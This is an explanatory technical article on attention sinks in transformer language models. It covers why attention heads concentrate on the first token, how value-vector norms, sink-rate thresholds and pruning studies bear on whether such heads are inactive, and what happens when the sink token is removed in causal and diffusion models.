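# Attention heads that attend to the first token: attention sinks and dormant heads

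## What does it mean for an attention head to attend to the first token?

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many other tokens in a text although it carries little content. In transformer language models, the sink is usually the first token, which is often just a marker for the start of the text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 99% of the attention heads in Llama 3 8B gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average.

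This seems odd, because an attention head moves information from one token's position to another's, and a start marker has almost no information to move. Whether nearly every head in such a model is idle depends on what an attention weight measures.

### Tokens and the causal mask

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, " tokenization" becomes " token" and "ization". A typical token covers three or four characters of English. Most vocabularies also contain control tokens, which don't represent text. One of these is the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which many models place before the text.

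Not every model has a BOS token, and the first token can be a sink even when it isn't a BOS token. TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internals of language models, prepends a BOS token by default, even for models trained without one. According to the notes in its core file, *HookedTransformer.py*, this is because attention heads tend to use the first position "as a resting state".

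The models discussed here are causal, meaning they predict each token from the tokens before it. A causal mask enforces this by blocking attention from any token to a later one. For example, the fifth token can attend only to tokens one to five.

The mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one that every token can attend to. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They call the initial tokens "globally visible" and give this as the reason sinks form there. The first token can attend only to itself, so, as Gu and colleagues point out, its state contains no information from other tokens. A model that always starts with the same BOS token therefore computes the same vectors at that position for every text.

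### How a head computes its output

At each token position the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token alone. Each layer adds to it, first through its attention heads and then through an MLP layer, a small network that processes each position separately. The model predicts the next token from the final vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that each head in a layer computes its output independently and adds it to the stream, so we can ask what a single head adds, even in a model with thousands of them.

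A head derives three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. To compute its output at token $i$, it compares the query of token $i$ with the key of each token $j$ that the mask allows. The result is a score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key vectors in coordinates. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

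$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The attention weights are all positive and sum to one, so a head cannot give zero attention overall. In the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that even if no earlier token is relevant to the current one, the head must still distribute the full weight of one among the available tokens.

The head's output is then the weighted sum of the value vectors:

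$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

(Here $v_j$ includes the last matrix multiplication, which converts the head's result into the format of the residual stream.)

Each token contributes its value vector multiplied by its attention weight, so a token with a large weight contributes little if its value vector is short. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) made this point against the then common practice of inferring a head's function from its attention weights. In BERT, an earlier model without a causal mask, the tokens that received the most attention tended to have short value vectors, which offset their large weights. The rank correlation between attention weight and value vector length was −0.69 for the separator token and close to zero for ordinary words.

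In causal models, the first token's residual stream contains massive activations, a few coordinates far larger than all the others. Yet Gu and colleagues found that its value vectors in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than average, which researchers later called value-state drain.

If the first token's value vector is close to zero, *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) writes the head's output as the weighted average of the other tokens' values, multiplied by $1 - \alpha_{i1}$. The weight on the first token, $\alpha_{i1}$, therefore scales down the head's whole output. At a weight of 0.5, the head adds half of what it would with no weight on the first token, and at 0.99 it adds a hundredth.

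### A worked example

In a text of four tokens, a head computing its output at the fourth token might give the tokens scores of 6, 0, 0 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 403.4, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 406.4. The first token therefore gets a weight of 403.4/406.4, or 0.993, and each of the others gets about 0.0025.

If the value vectors have lengths (norms) of 0.1, 5, 5 and 5, the first token contributes a vector of length 0.993 × 0.1, or about 0.099. The other three contribute vectors of length 0.012 each, or 0.037 together if they all point the same way. The output therefore has a length of at most 0.136. If the first token's value vector also had length 5, the output would have a length of about 5, roughly 36 times that maximum, but a plot of the attention weights would look the same.

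Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 0, −6, −6 and −6 would give the same weights as 6, 0, 0 and 0. A weight of 0.993 on the first token can therefore result from a strong match to that token or from a poor match to all the others.

The numbers in the example are somewhat extreme, since the first token's value vector is only 2% as long as the others. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compared the length of the first token's value vector with that of a typical one from the same head, in five open models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, and found median ratios between 0.05 and 0.30. With those ratios, the maximum output in the example rises to between 0.29 and 1.53. "Almost nothing" is a fair description of the low end, but at the high end the head still adds a vector nearly a third as long as it would if it attended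 fully to an ordinary token.

The length of a head's output also depends on the directions of the value vectors. If the three small contributions in the example all point opposite to the first token's, the output shrinks to 0.062 instead of growing to 0.136. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) found that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3.1 8B point slightly away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite). A head's output therefore may not keep shrinking as the first token's weight approaches one. As an exaggerated case, if the first token's value in the example pointed exactly opposite to the other three, the contributions would cancel at a weight of 0.98, and the output would grow back to 0.1 at a weight of 1. Cunningham and Muça Cirone observed a milder version of this in practice,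 with the shortest outputs at weights clearly below one.

They also measured how well attention weights alone predict each token's contribution, meaning how far its weighted value vector pushes the attention output in the output's final direction. The weight accounted for 45% of the variation in contribution among tokens after the first, but only 8% for the first token, which usually receives the most attention.

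For this reason, many researchers now look at weights and values together. Elhage and colleagues already multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector in their attention maps. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) identifies the token pairs that matter to a head by the size of the output they produce.

### Ablation

The length of a head's output vector still does not measure its importance, because a small vector may affect a later layer more than a large one does. Researchers usually test importance by ablation. They replace a component's output with zero, or with its average over many texts, then run the model again and check how much worse its predictions become. If the predictions don't change, the model did not need that component on that text.

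Researchers can ablate parts of a head in the same way. Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vectors without changing the attention weights, in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose steadily as the vectors approached zero. So those short vectors, taken together across nearly all layers, helped the model predict text, but the experiment does not show that any particular head mattered.

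### The sink rate

Most papers on the subject report how common the pattern is with a single number, the sink rate, which Gu and colleagues introduced. For each head $h$, one takes the weight that each of the $T$ tokens in a text gives to the first token and averages these weights. The sink rate is the share of heads whose average exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\bar{\alpha}_h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha^{(h)}_{i1}, \qquad \text{sink rate} = \frac{\text{number of heads with } \bar{\alpha}_h > \varepsilon}{\text{number of heads}}$$

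Gu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3 because it was reasonably strict and not too sensitive to the length of the text, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best threshold. Length still affects the first token's weight. In the four-token example, if the first score stays at 6 and all others are 0, the weight falls from 0.993 with four tokens to 0.86 with 64 and to 0.50 with about 400, because the sum has more terms. Gu and colleagues therefore advise fixing the length, for instance at 64 tokens, before comparing models.

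The threshold of 0.3 is still in use, even outside transformers. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) adapts it to Mamba, an architecture without softmax attention. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.3 by default but switches to 0.8 for the Llama 3.1 family, where it reports sink rates of 46% for the 8B model, 73% for the 70B model and 78% for the 405B model. Gu and colleagues found a rate of 99% for Llama 3 8B, which is much the same model as Llama 3.1 8B. The gap probably comes from the much higher threshold and the different prompts, rather than from a change in the model, so published sink rates are comparable only when they were measured with the same set-up.

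A sink rate is also easy to mistake for a share of attention. Barbero and colleagues write in their introduction that almost 80% of the attention in a typical Llama 405B prompt falls on the BOS token, but the section they cite for this reports that 78% of heads are sinks. If 78% of heads each give the first token at least 0.8 of their attention, the token receives at least about 63% of the total. The actual share may well be higher, but the sink rate does not establish that.

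The survey by Su and colleagues defines a sink differently, as a token whose total received attention exceeds the average token's by a large factor, such as 1,000. The attention weights from each token sum to one, so the average total is also one, and with a factor of 1,000, no text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can contain a sink.

The more serious limitation of the sink rate is that it averages over positions. A head might give the first token a weight of 0.99 at 40% of positions and almost none at the other 60%, where it attends to ordinary words and moves plenty of information. Its average would be about 0.4, so it would count as a sink head with a threshold of 0.3 but not with 0.8, and neither label would describe it well. The choice of text raises a similar problem, because a head that is inactive on one kind of text may be active on another. Luger and colleagues found that what a head does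 across a broad range of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

Early studies called this pattern "null attention" and mostly did not examine it further. But a head can attend mostly to the first token and still affect the model's computation. Its output is usually small but not zero, and an average over one set of texts is weak evidence about what the head does at any single token. A head with this pattern may be doing nothing, doing nothing only for now, or doing something else.

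## Why were these heads first read as doing nothing?

The idea that these heads do nothing dates from 2019, when several research groups were trying to find out whether attention heads track grammar. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) ran 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia through GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, to see how much of each head's attention went to nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. On average, 57% of attention went to the first token of the sentence, and in some heads over 97% did.

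The causal mask accounts for part of this, since the early tokens in a sentence have few others to attend to. But a head that spread its attention evenly over the available tokens would give the first one an average of only about 14% of its attention in a sentence of 28 tokens, roughly the average length in the sample. The first token's content doesn't explain the rest, because the first token was whatever each sentence began with.

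Vig and Belinkov judged attention to the first token "not informative", named it "null attention" and excluded it from their analysis. They wrote that other tokens seemed to attend to the first one by default when nothing elsewhere was relevant. Some heads put more than 97% of their attention on the first token, which they considered consistent with recent findings that removing individual heads often does a model little harm.

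### One token or the whole head?

The remark about defaults is that a head does nothing on a particular token, while the remark about losing heads is that a head is inactive as a whole, so the model could do without it.

We can't determine which claim is true even from an average weight of 97%, because an average hides differences between positions. In sentences of 28 tokens, a head could average 97% and still attend to something else about once every two sentences, and it might be essential when it does.

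In fact, Vig and Belinkov had some evidence that null attention varied from token to token. For each part of speech, they measured what share of a head's attention came from words of that type. With the first token excluded, the attention left over from token $i$ is $1 - \alpha_{i1}$, so the share for a part of speech $t$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{\sum_{i \in t} (1 - \alpha_{i1})}{\sum_{i} (1 - \alpha_{i1})}$$

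If every word gave the first token the same weight, this share would be about the frequency of that part of speech in the text, in every head. But for 7 of the 16 parts of speech, at least one head had a share more than twice the average. In those heads, the weight on the first token must have depended on which word was attending. The differences may have been small in absolute terms, though. In a head that gives the first token 97% of its attention on average, a doubled share could mean that some words give it 94%.

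### The pruning studies

The case for the stronger claim, that whole heads are inactive, came from pruning, which permanently removes parts of a trained model. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads in each attention layer, and a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They ablated the heads one at a time, setting each output to zero. In the translation model's encoder, which reads the source sentence, only 8 of the 96 ablations changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and four of those eight improved it.

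Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model", which is weaker than saying that most heads do nothing. If two heads do the same job, either one can be removed without harm as long as the other remains.

Their other experiments suggest that this kind of duplication was common. When they removed heads together, starting with the ones that seemed least important, they could take out about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance fell sharply. When they pruned only the encoder, leaving 20% of its heads, the translation model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 36 to around 30. Yet more than 90% of the encoder's heads had made no significant difference when removed individually. If all of those heads had been doing nothing, removing most of them at once should have barely lowered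 the score.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) later gave a similar warning in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They noted that ablating one head can understate its importance, because an important mechanism may rely on two heads but still work reasonably well with one. They added that ablation can also overstate a head's importance, because removing a head with no meaningful role may still disturb the MLP layers after it.

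In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) got a more dramatic result with a different method. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number that training could push to zero, then continued training an English-to-Russian translation model with a penalty on open gates. This removed 38 of the model's 48 encoder heads and lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU. The heads that remained longest had recognizable functions, such as attending to the neighboring word or linking a verb to its subject.

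However, the rest of the encoder was still being trained while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could take over work from the pruned ones. Voita and colleagues saw this happen. As the number of heads fell, some that had attended to neighboring words also began to track syntax. Ten heads are evidently enough for a good encoder, but the other 38 may have been doing useful work before pruning began.

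Both studies also averaged over many sentences. Each gate had one value for all inputs, and a BLEU score covers a whole test set, so a head that matters at only a few tokens could easily go unnoticed. Michel and colleagues faced a version of this problem when ranking heads for removal. They had to take the absolute value of each head's estimated effect on each example so that strong positive and negative effects would not cancel out.

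To check whether the same heads mattered on different data, they repeated the single-head test for each model on a second data set. The effects on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5, so the heads that mattered most on one tended to matter most on the other. Importance was therefore not just an accident of the test set, but with a correlation of that size, many heads could still matter on only one kind of text.

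A more basic problem is that neither study examined null attention. Neither tested GPT-2 or chose heads by how much they attended to the first token. Voita and colleagues even left out the end-of-sentence token when they measured how strongly heads focus on single tokens, because "it is not a real token". Connecting null attention with pruning would require removing the 97% heads from GPT-2 and seeing what happened, whereas Vig and Belinkov had only an analogy with other models.

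A model can also have dispensable heads for reasons unrelated to attention sinks. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model of attention. In that model, the number of heads one could remove without much loss was close to the total number of heads minus the number of hidden features in the data. Some heads were dispensable just because the model had more than the task needed.

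Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues gave a similar explanation in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019). They found the same few attention patterns repeated across many of BERT's heads, and took this as a sign that the model had more parameters than it needed. Disabling certain heads even improved its performance. But the heads' impact varied from task to task, which is hard to explain if they were simply switched off.

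*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) still cites the two 2019 pruning studies as evidence of redundancy among heads. It also cites newer work in which a head's effect depends on the context.

### The separator token in BERT

The evidence that heads do nothing at particular tokens was better from the start, and most of it came from BERT. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) gave the model 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Each had at most 128 tokens and consisted of two paragraphs, each followed by a separator token. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separators. If attention were spread evenly, two tokens out of 128 would receive less than 2%.

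BERT has no causal mask, so the separators' position gives them no special advantage. Clark and colleagues suggested that they draw attention because they are always available. BERT learns by predicting hidden words, but training never hides the separators or the marker at the start of the text. Periods and commas, which are so common that they are almost always available too, drew a lot of attention in the last layers.

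The separator gave more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other separator. This is evidence against another explanation, that the separator collects a summary of its paragraph for other heads to read, because a separator doing that should attend broadly to the words of the paragraph.

They then looked at heads with known functions. In one head in layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs. This head picked out the right verb for 86.8% of direct objects, compared with 40% for a rule that always chooses the word two places back. Words that weren't nouns, and so couldn't be direct objects, mostly attended to the separator instead. Clark and colleagues therefore speculated that attention to the separator is a kind of "no-op" for when the head's function does not apply.

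This is a claim about single tokens. The head in layer 8 performs a specific function well, but that function applies only to direct objects, and most words in a sentence are not direct objects. Someone who saw only the head's average attention could easily mistake it for an inactive head. But the evidence was thin, because it came from inspecting example attention maps rather than counting how often heads behave this way.

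Their other test used gradients to calculate how much a small change in each attention weight would change the model's prediction error. From layer 5 onward, where attention to the separator becomes high, the gradients for that attention were very small. They inferred that attending more or less to the separator makes little difference to BERT's output.

Small gradients suggest that attention to the separator adds little, but they don't show that the head could safely put that attention elsewhere. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head that attends less to the separator must attend more to something else. Moving a weight of 0.1 from the separator to a word changes the head's output by 0.1 times the difference between their value vectors, which may be large even when the separator's own vector is close to zero. If the separator is a no-op, moving attention from it to an ordinary word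 should cause problems.

### Short value vectors

A no-op requires that a head collect almost no information when it attends to the separator. Kobayashi and colleagues noticed that nobody had measured this. In 992 passages of the same kind, they found that short value vectors offset the large weights on the separators, the opening marker and punctuation.

This was the most direct support so far for the idea of a no-op. It also helps explain the small gradients. Since a head's output $o_i$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors, the gradient of the prediction error $L$ with respect to one attention weight is

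$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$$

A short value vector $v_j$ tends to make this gradient small, no matter how important the rest of the head's output is. The gradients and the vector lengths are therefore not independent evidence.

In BERT, the more common a word was, the shorter its value vector tended to be. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its value vector was 0.75, and still 0.69 with special tokens and punctuation excluded. BERT seems to discount common words in general, so a short value vector alone doesn't show that heads attend to a token when they are doing nothing.

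A near-zero contribution from the separator also doesn't show that a head is inactive, because the head may still collect plenty of information from a verb a few tokens later. To show that the head is doing nothing, one would have to measure at least its whole output at every token.

Many researchers still left special tokens out of their analyses. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, objected that if attention to these tokens matters when the model runs, conclusions based only on attention between words are unwarranted. It described the functions of special tokens as "not yet well understood".

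### Induction heads at rest

By 2021, researchers had a clear example of a head that attends to the first token but is still important. Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in small models that had attention layers but no MLP layers. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, the head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. If there is no earlier occurrence, the head attends to the first token and does nothing. Elhage and colleagues called this a default or resting position.

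Olsson and colleagues ablated individual heads in small models and found that removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text. Yet on a text with few repetitions, an induction head's attention map would show mostly null attention, so the same head would look inactive on one passage and active on the next.

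Adam Scherlis tested a simple version of this account in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. He replaced an induction head's attention scores with a rule that let it attend only to the first token and to exact matches of the repeated pattern. The rule recovered about 65% of the change in prediction error caused by removing the head. Allowing the head to match longer sequences as well recovered another 10%.

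So a description with little more than two options, resting and copying, captures most of what this head contributed. The remaining quarter may include fuzzier matches that a strict rule would miss. The result also covers only one head, chosen because its function was already known. Many of the heads that attend to the first token in larger models have no known function, so nobody could write such a rule for them.

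### Learning to do nothing

Engineers often store a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computing time, but this works badly when a few activations are far larger than the rest. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort studied this problem in *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) and found that more than 97% of these outliers in BERT appeared at separators, periods and commas.

Bondarenko and colleagues examined a head associated with the coordinate where outliers were most frequent. On some inputs, the head put almost all its attention on separators and punctuation, whose value vectors were small, so it left the token representations nearly unchanged. They proposed that training produces the outliers because softmax makes it hard for a head to add nothing.

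Their argument starts from the fact that softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. To add almost nothing, a head must score the separator far above every other token. For example, with 127 other tokens that score equally, the gap must be about 9.4 for them to receive a combined 1% of the attention. Each further tenfold reduction adds about 2.3 to the gap. The model rescales its activations between layers, which shrinks large values, so an earlier MLP layer must produce enormous ones to keep the gap wide. Because the other weights never reach zero, training can always reduce them further by making these outliers larger.

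The 2019 studies had treated the no-op as something visible in an attention map. In this newer account, the model also needs extreme values elsewhere in the network to produce it. Bondarenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in a vision transformer, a model that processes images as a grid of patches. Attention there went to uninformative patches, such as those in the background. Their value vectors were shorter than those of other patches, though not as close to zero as in BERT. A head can evidently learn a no-op even when its input has no separator, start marker or text.

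The head that Bondarenko and colleagues examined in BERT did nothing on only some inputs, although their paper's subtitle, which refers to "helping attention heads do nothing", sounds like a claim about whole heads. On other inputs, the head still gave much of its attention to separators and punctuation but gave some to other tokens. It therefore updated the representations of some tokens and left others almost unchanged, which they called a "selective" update. They showed this with example inputs and did not measure how often the head switched between the two patterns or what kind of text made it switch. Later studies investigated this by comparing the same heads on different kinds of input.

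## What breaks when the first token is removed?

If attention to the first token is a no-op, removing that token should disturb the model. The early studies of GPT-2 and BERT didn't test this. Guangxuan Xiao came across the effect in 2023, as an intern at Meta working on conversations longer than a model's training texts. In MIT Han Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, Xiao recalls that models began producing nonsense as soon as the first few tokens dropped out of memory. Attention maps of Llama 2 showed large weights on those tokens. Xiao took the name "attention sink" from graph theory, where a sink is a node with incoming but no outgoing connections.

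### The sliding window

When a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with every token. One way to limit its size is a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent tokens and discards the oldest one each time a new one arrives.

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao and colleagues ran Llama 2 13B on a 65,000-token book with a cache of the 1,024 most recent tokens, and the model's perplexity was 5,158. When they instead kept the book's first four tokens in the cache permanently, along with the 1,020 most recent tokens, perplexity fell to 5.40.

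A chat version of Llama 2 70B failed just as badly at answering questions. It got 91.3% of a set of science questions right when given them one at a time, but only 0.1% when given them as one long stream with a sliding window. Keeping the first four tokens raised its score on the stream to 91.4%.

The damage varied a great deal between models. These are the perplexities that Xiao and colleagues measured on a collection of books, with a cache of 4,096 tokens for Llama and 2,048 for the others:

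| Initial tokens kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |
| MPT 7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Pythia 12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| Falcon 7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Falcon and Pythia became clearly worse without the initial tokens, but they didn't collapse. Restoring a single initial token fully recovered performance in three of the four models.

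### Why the predictions fail

Xiao and colleagues explain the collapse by the denominator of the softmax. The first token's term is often by far the largest in that sum, so without it all the other weights grow. If a head at token $i$ gave the first token a weight of $\alpha_{i1}$, each remaining weight becomes

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1 - \alpha_{i1}}$$

In the earlier four-token example, the last three tokens have equal scores, so without the first token each gets a weight of 1/3, about 135 times as much as before. Their value vectors each have length 5, so the maximum length of the head's output rises from about 0.14 to 5. The output reaches that maximum only if the three vectors point the same way, but its length is still about 2.9 if they are at right angles to each other.

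The head scored these three tokens equally, so with the first token removed, it adds the average of their value vectors to the residual stream at full strength. This happens in most of the model's heads at once, and each layer passes the result on to the next.

By the same formula, the heads that gave the first token the most weight change the most. Removing that token increases a head's other weights by 11% if its weight was 0.1, and multiplies them by 100 if its weight was 0.99. The largest disturbance therefore comes from the heads that were contributing the least.

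### Does the first token carry information?

The perplexity of 5,158 shows only that the heads need somewhere to put their attention. It doesn't show that the start of the book contained something important, because a token can be essential for this purpose without carrying any information about the text.

Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with four line breaks. Perplexity rose only from 5.40 to 5.60, so the content of the original tokens mattered very little.

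Line breaks aren't perfectly neutral, though, because some models treat them as sinks even when they aren't the first token. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the massive activations that accompany sinks appeared in Llama 2 7B at the first token and at the first period or line break. In Llama 2 13B, the model used in the line-break test, they appeared only at the first token, whatever it was, so the line breaks in that test probably worked because of their position.

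Xiao and colleagues also tested a slow method that, for each new token, treats the recent tokens as a fresh text and recomputes all their keys and values. It predicted text about as well as keeping the initial tokens, even though the start of the book was gone. With this method, the oldest token in the window becomes the first token of a text, so it can attend only to itself and can serve as a sink. An ordinary sliding window fails because it discards the sink without creating a new one. Its oldest token keeps the key and value that the model computed when that token was in the middle of the book.

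The sink still contributes something, since predictions got worse when Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank its value vectors. A constant vector can be useful to a model without carrying any information about the text.

### Dependence on a particular token

How much a model depends on a sink can vary greatly with its training. Xiao and colleagues trained two models with 160 million parameters identically, except that one had a special sink token at the start of every training sample. With an ordinary sliding window, the standard model had a perplexity of 27.87. Keeping one initial token lowered this to 18.49, and keeping two lowered it to 18.05. The other model had a perplexity of 18.01 when only its sink token was kept, and 1,235 without that token.

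A consistent sink made the model easier to run with a small cache but much more fragile. Xiao and colleagues think Llama 2 needed several initial tokens because its training sequences lacked a consistent first token. Its developers inserted BOS tokens before cutting the text into training sequences, so most sequences began with an arbitrary token.

Documents vary in length, so developers commonly join them and cut the result into sequences of equal length, a procedure called packing. A BOS token may mark the start of each document, but a sequence can begin in the middle of a document. Barbero and colleagues tested whether a sink has to be a BOS token by training models with 120 million parameters on data packed in different ways. They then measured the sink rate and the prediction error with and without BOS.

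In a model trained with BOS at the start of every sequence, the sink rate was 90.84%. Removing BOS cut it to 0.05% and raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56 (a rise in perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900). The first word of the text, now in first position, didn't become a sink.

When BOS had no fixed place in training, a sink formed on whatever token came first. This sink was somewhat weaker, with a sink rate of about 65%, but the loss was the same as in the model with a fixed BOS. Another model was also trained without a fixed place for BOS, and a mask kept each token from attending to other documents. Removing BOS barely hurt that model's performance.

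A sink therefore doesn't have to be a BOS token, but a model that always had one in training may depend on it. The rise to 7.56 is hard to attribute to the lost sink alone, since that model was never trained on a sequence without BOS at the start. Barbero and colleagues take the result as evidence that models use the sink to avoid over-mixing, which blurs the differences between tokens. But the result would be the same if heads used the sink only as a place to put their attention while inactive.

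The first token can act as an attention sink even in meaningless text. Gu and colleagues fed Llama 3 8B sequences of random tokens and measured a sink rate of 91%. But when they repeated a single token throughout the sequence, the rate fell to zero. In Llama's architecture, identical tokens have identical internal states, so they all develop massive activations, and attention spreads across them.

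### Removing BOS from released models

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, removed BOS from the input of several released models and tested them on 1,024 texts of at most 64 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B barely changed. Its sink rate fell from 93.7% to 89.4%, and its loss rose from 2.66 to 2.79. The drop in sink rate came almost entirely from the first two layers, and from the third layer on, the rate was about 95% with or without BOS.

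This resembles the behavior of the small models trained with BOS in no fixed position. It is consistent with how Llama 2's training data was packed, if Meta prepared Llama 3.1's data similarly. Peng and colleagues, however, assume that BOS was always the first token in Llama's training. If they are right, a model of this size must have learned to turn any first token into a sink anyway, unlike the small models trained with a fixed BOS.

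Removing BOS from Mistral 7B's input cut the sink rate at the first position from 87.5% to 1.9%, much as in the small models with a fixed BOS, but the loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. If the test of whether heads need a sink is whether removing it does harm, Mistral's heads don't seem to need one.

Peng and colleagues suggest that Mistral learned other ways to switch heads off because the sliding attention window used in training often excluded BOS. But they measured the sink only at the first position, so they would have missed a sink that had moved to another position.

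### Sinks at delimiters

Mistral's sink appears to move when BOS is absent. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) examined a short example text in Mistral 7B. Without BOS, the massive activations and much of the attention were at the first period rather than the first token. When BOS was at the start, it became the sink and the period lost its massive activations. When BOS was inserted after the period instead, both tokens had massive activations.

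Removing BOS does Mistral little harm because the period then acts as a sink instead. The period does this only when no BOS comes before it.

Sun and colleagues found massive activations at delimiters and at words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of", in Mistral 7B, Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B and several other models. In GPT-2 and MPT, only the first token had them. Sun and colleagues suggest that tokens with little meaning work well as sinks because the model loses little information when it overwrites them.

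Substitutes of this kind may also explain why Falcon worked fairly well with the sliding window. A window of recent text usually contains some punctuation, whereas Llama 2 7B has a second sink only at the first period or line break, which soon leaves the window too. This is a guess, because Sun and colleagues examined Falcon 40B rather than 7B, and in Mixtral, a model in the same group, the extra sinks appeared mostly near the start of long texts.

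*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of position from that of the token by swapping BOS with the sixteenth token in 64-token texts. In Llama 2 7B, the sink rate after the swap was 92% at the first position, which now held an ordinary token, and 76% at BOS. In Mistral, the rates were 17% and 64%. The Llama rates add up to more than 100% because one head can give more than 0.3 of its attention to each position.

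Both models therefore respond to position and to BOS itself, but in very different proportions. When the text contained no BOS, Mistral's sink rate was 3.4% at position 1 and 3.7% at position 16. In the four other models that Kiya and colleagues tested, the rate at position 16 was below 1%. Mistral's similar rates at the two positions are what one would expect if its sinks were at punctuation marks, whose positions differ from text to text.

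### Sinks that move

There is even less reason for diffusion language models to use the first token. They start with a sequence of mask tokens and replace them with words over many steps. They also have no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other token.

Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) studied three such models in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* and found sinks in the middle and at the end of sequences as well as at the start. Many of them moved or vanished from one step to the next. In LLaDA, a model trained from scratch, whitespace tokens and mask tokens each made up about 37% of the sinks. In Dream, which its developers built from an ordinary language model, sinks often started at the rightmost mask token and moved left as words replaced the masks. In the third model, MMaDA, sinks mostly stayed in place.

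These sinks have short value vectors too. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports an average length of 2.36 for 10,000 sink tokens in LLaDA and 7.60 for 10,000 other tokens. The ratio of 0.31 is close to the upper end of the range for the first token in causal models.

Removing a sink does much less damage in the diffusion language models LLaDA and Dream than in Llama 3.1 8B. Rulli and colleagues blocked attention to the strongest sink in each head while the diffusion models solved grade-school math problems. LLaDA's accuracy fell from 76% to 75% and Dream's from 82% to 79%. When they did much the same to Llama, its accuracy fell from 85% to 2%.

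One proposed explanation for diffusion models' robustness to losing a sink is the way they generate text. At each step, the model fills in only the words it is most confident about, so it can leave those disrupted by the missing sink until later. Heads may also switch to another sink. Blocking ten sinks instead of one lowered LLaDA's accuracy to 55%, which suggests that the model relies on substitute sinks and can run out of them.

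The comparison with Llama has a weakness, however, because Rulli and colleagues used the previous step's attention weights to choose which tokens to block. If a sink had moved since then, they blocked its old position and left the new one open, which could explain some of the robustness.

Zhang and colleagues tried the opposite and gave diffusion models a permanent sink. They added a token that every other token could attend to, but that could attend only to itself. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on a set of easy science questions from 44.7% to 55.5%, and scores on most of the other benchmarks rose too. With 1.5 billion parameters and more training, the gain on the science questions was smaller, from 65.5% to 68.2%. The extra token worked about as well at the end of the sequence as at the beginning, so a sink doesn't have to come first if every token can attend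 to it.

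## When does a dormant head switch on?

If a head attends to the first token when it has nothing useful to add, it should attend elsewhere when it has something to add. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) makes this idea testable. It calls a head active on a token if the head adds a substantial vector to the residual stream there, and dormant if it adds very little. A head can therefore be active on one token and dormant on the next.

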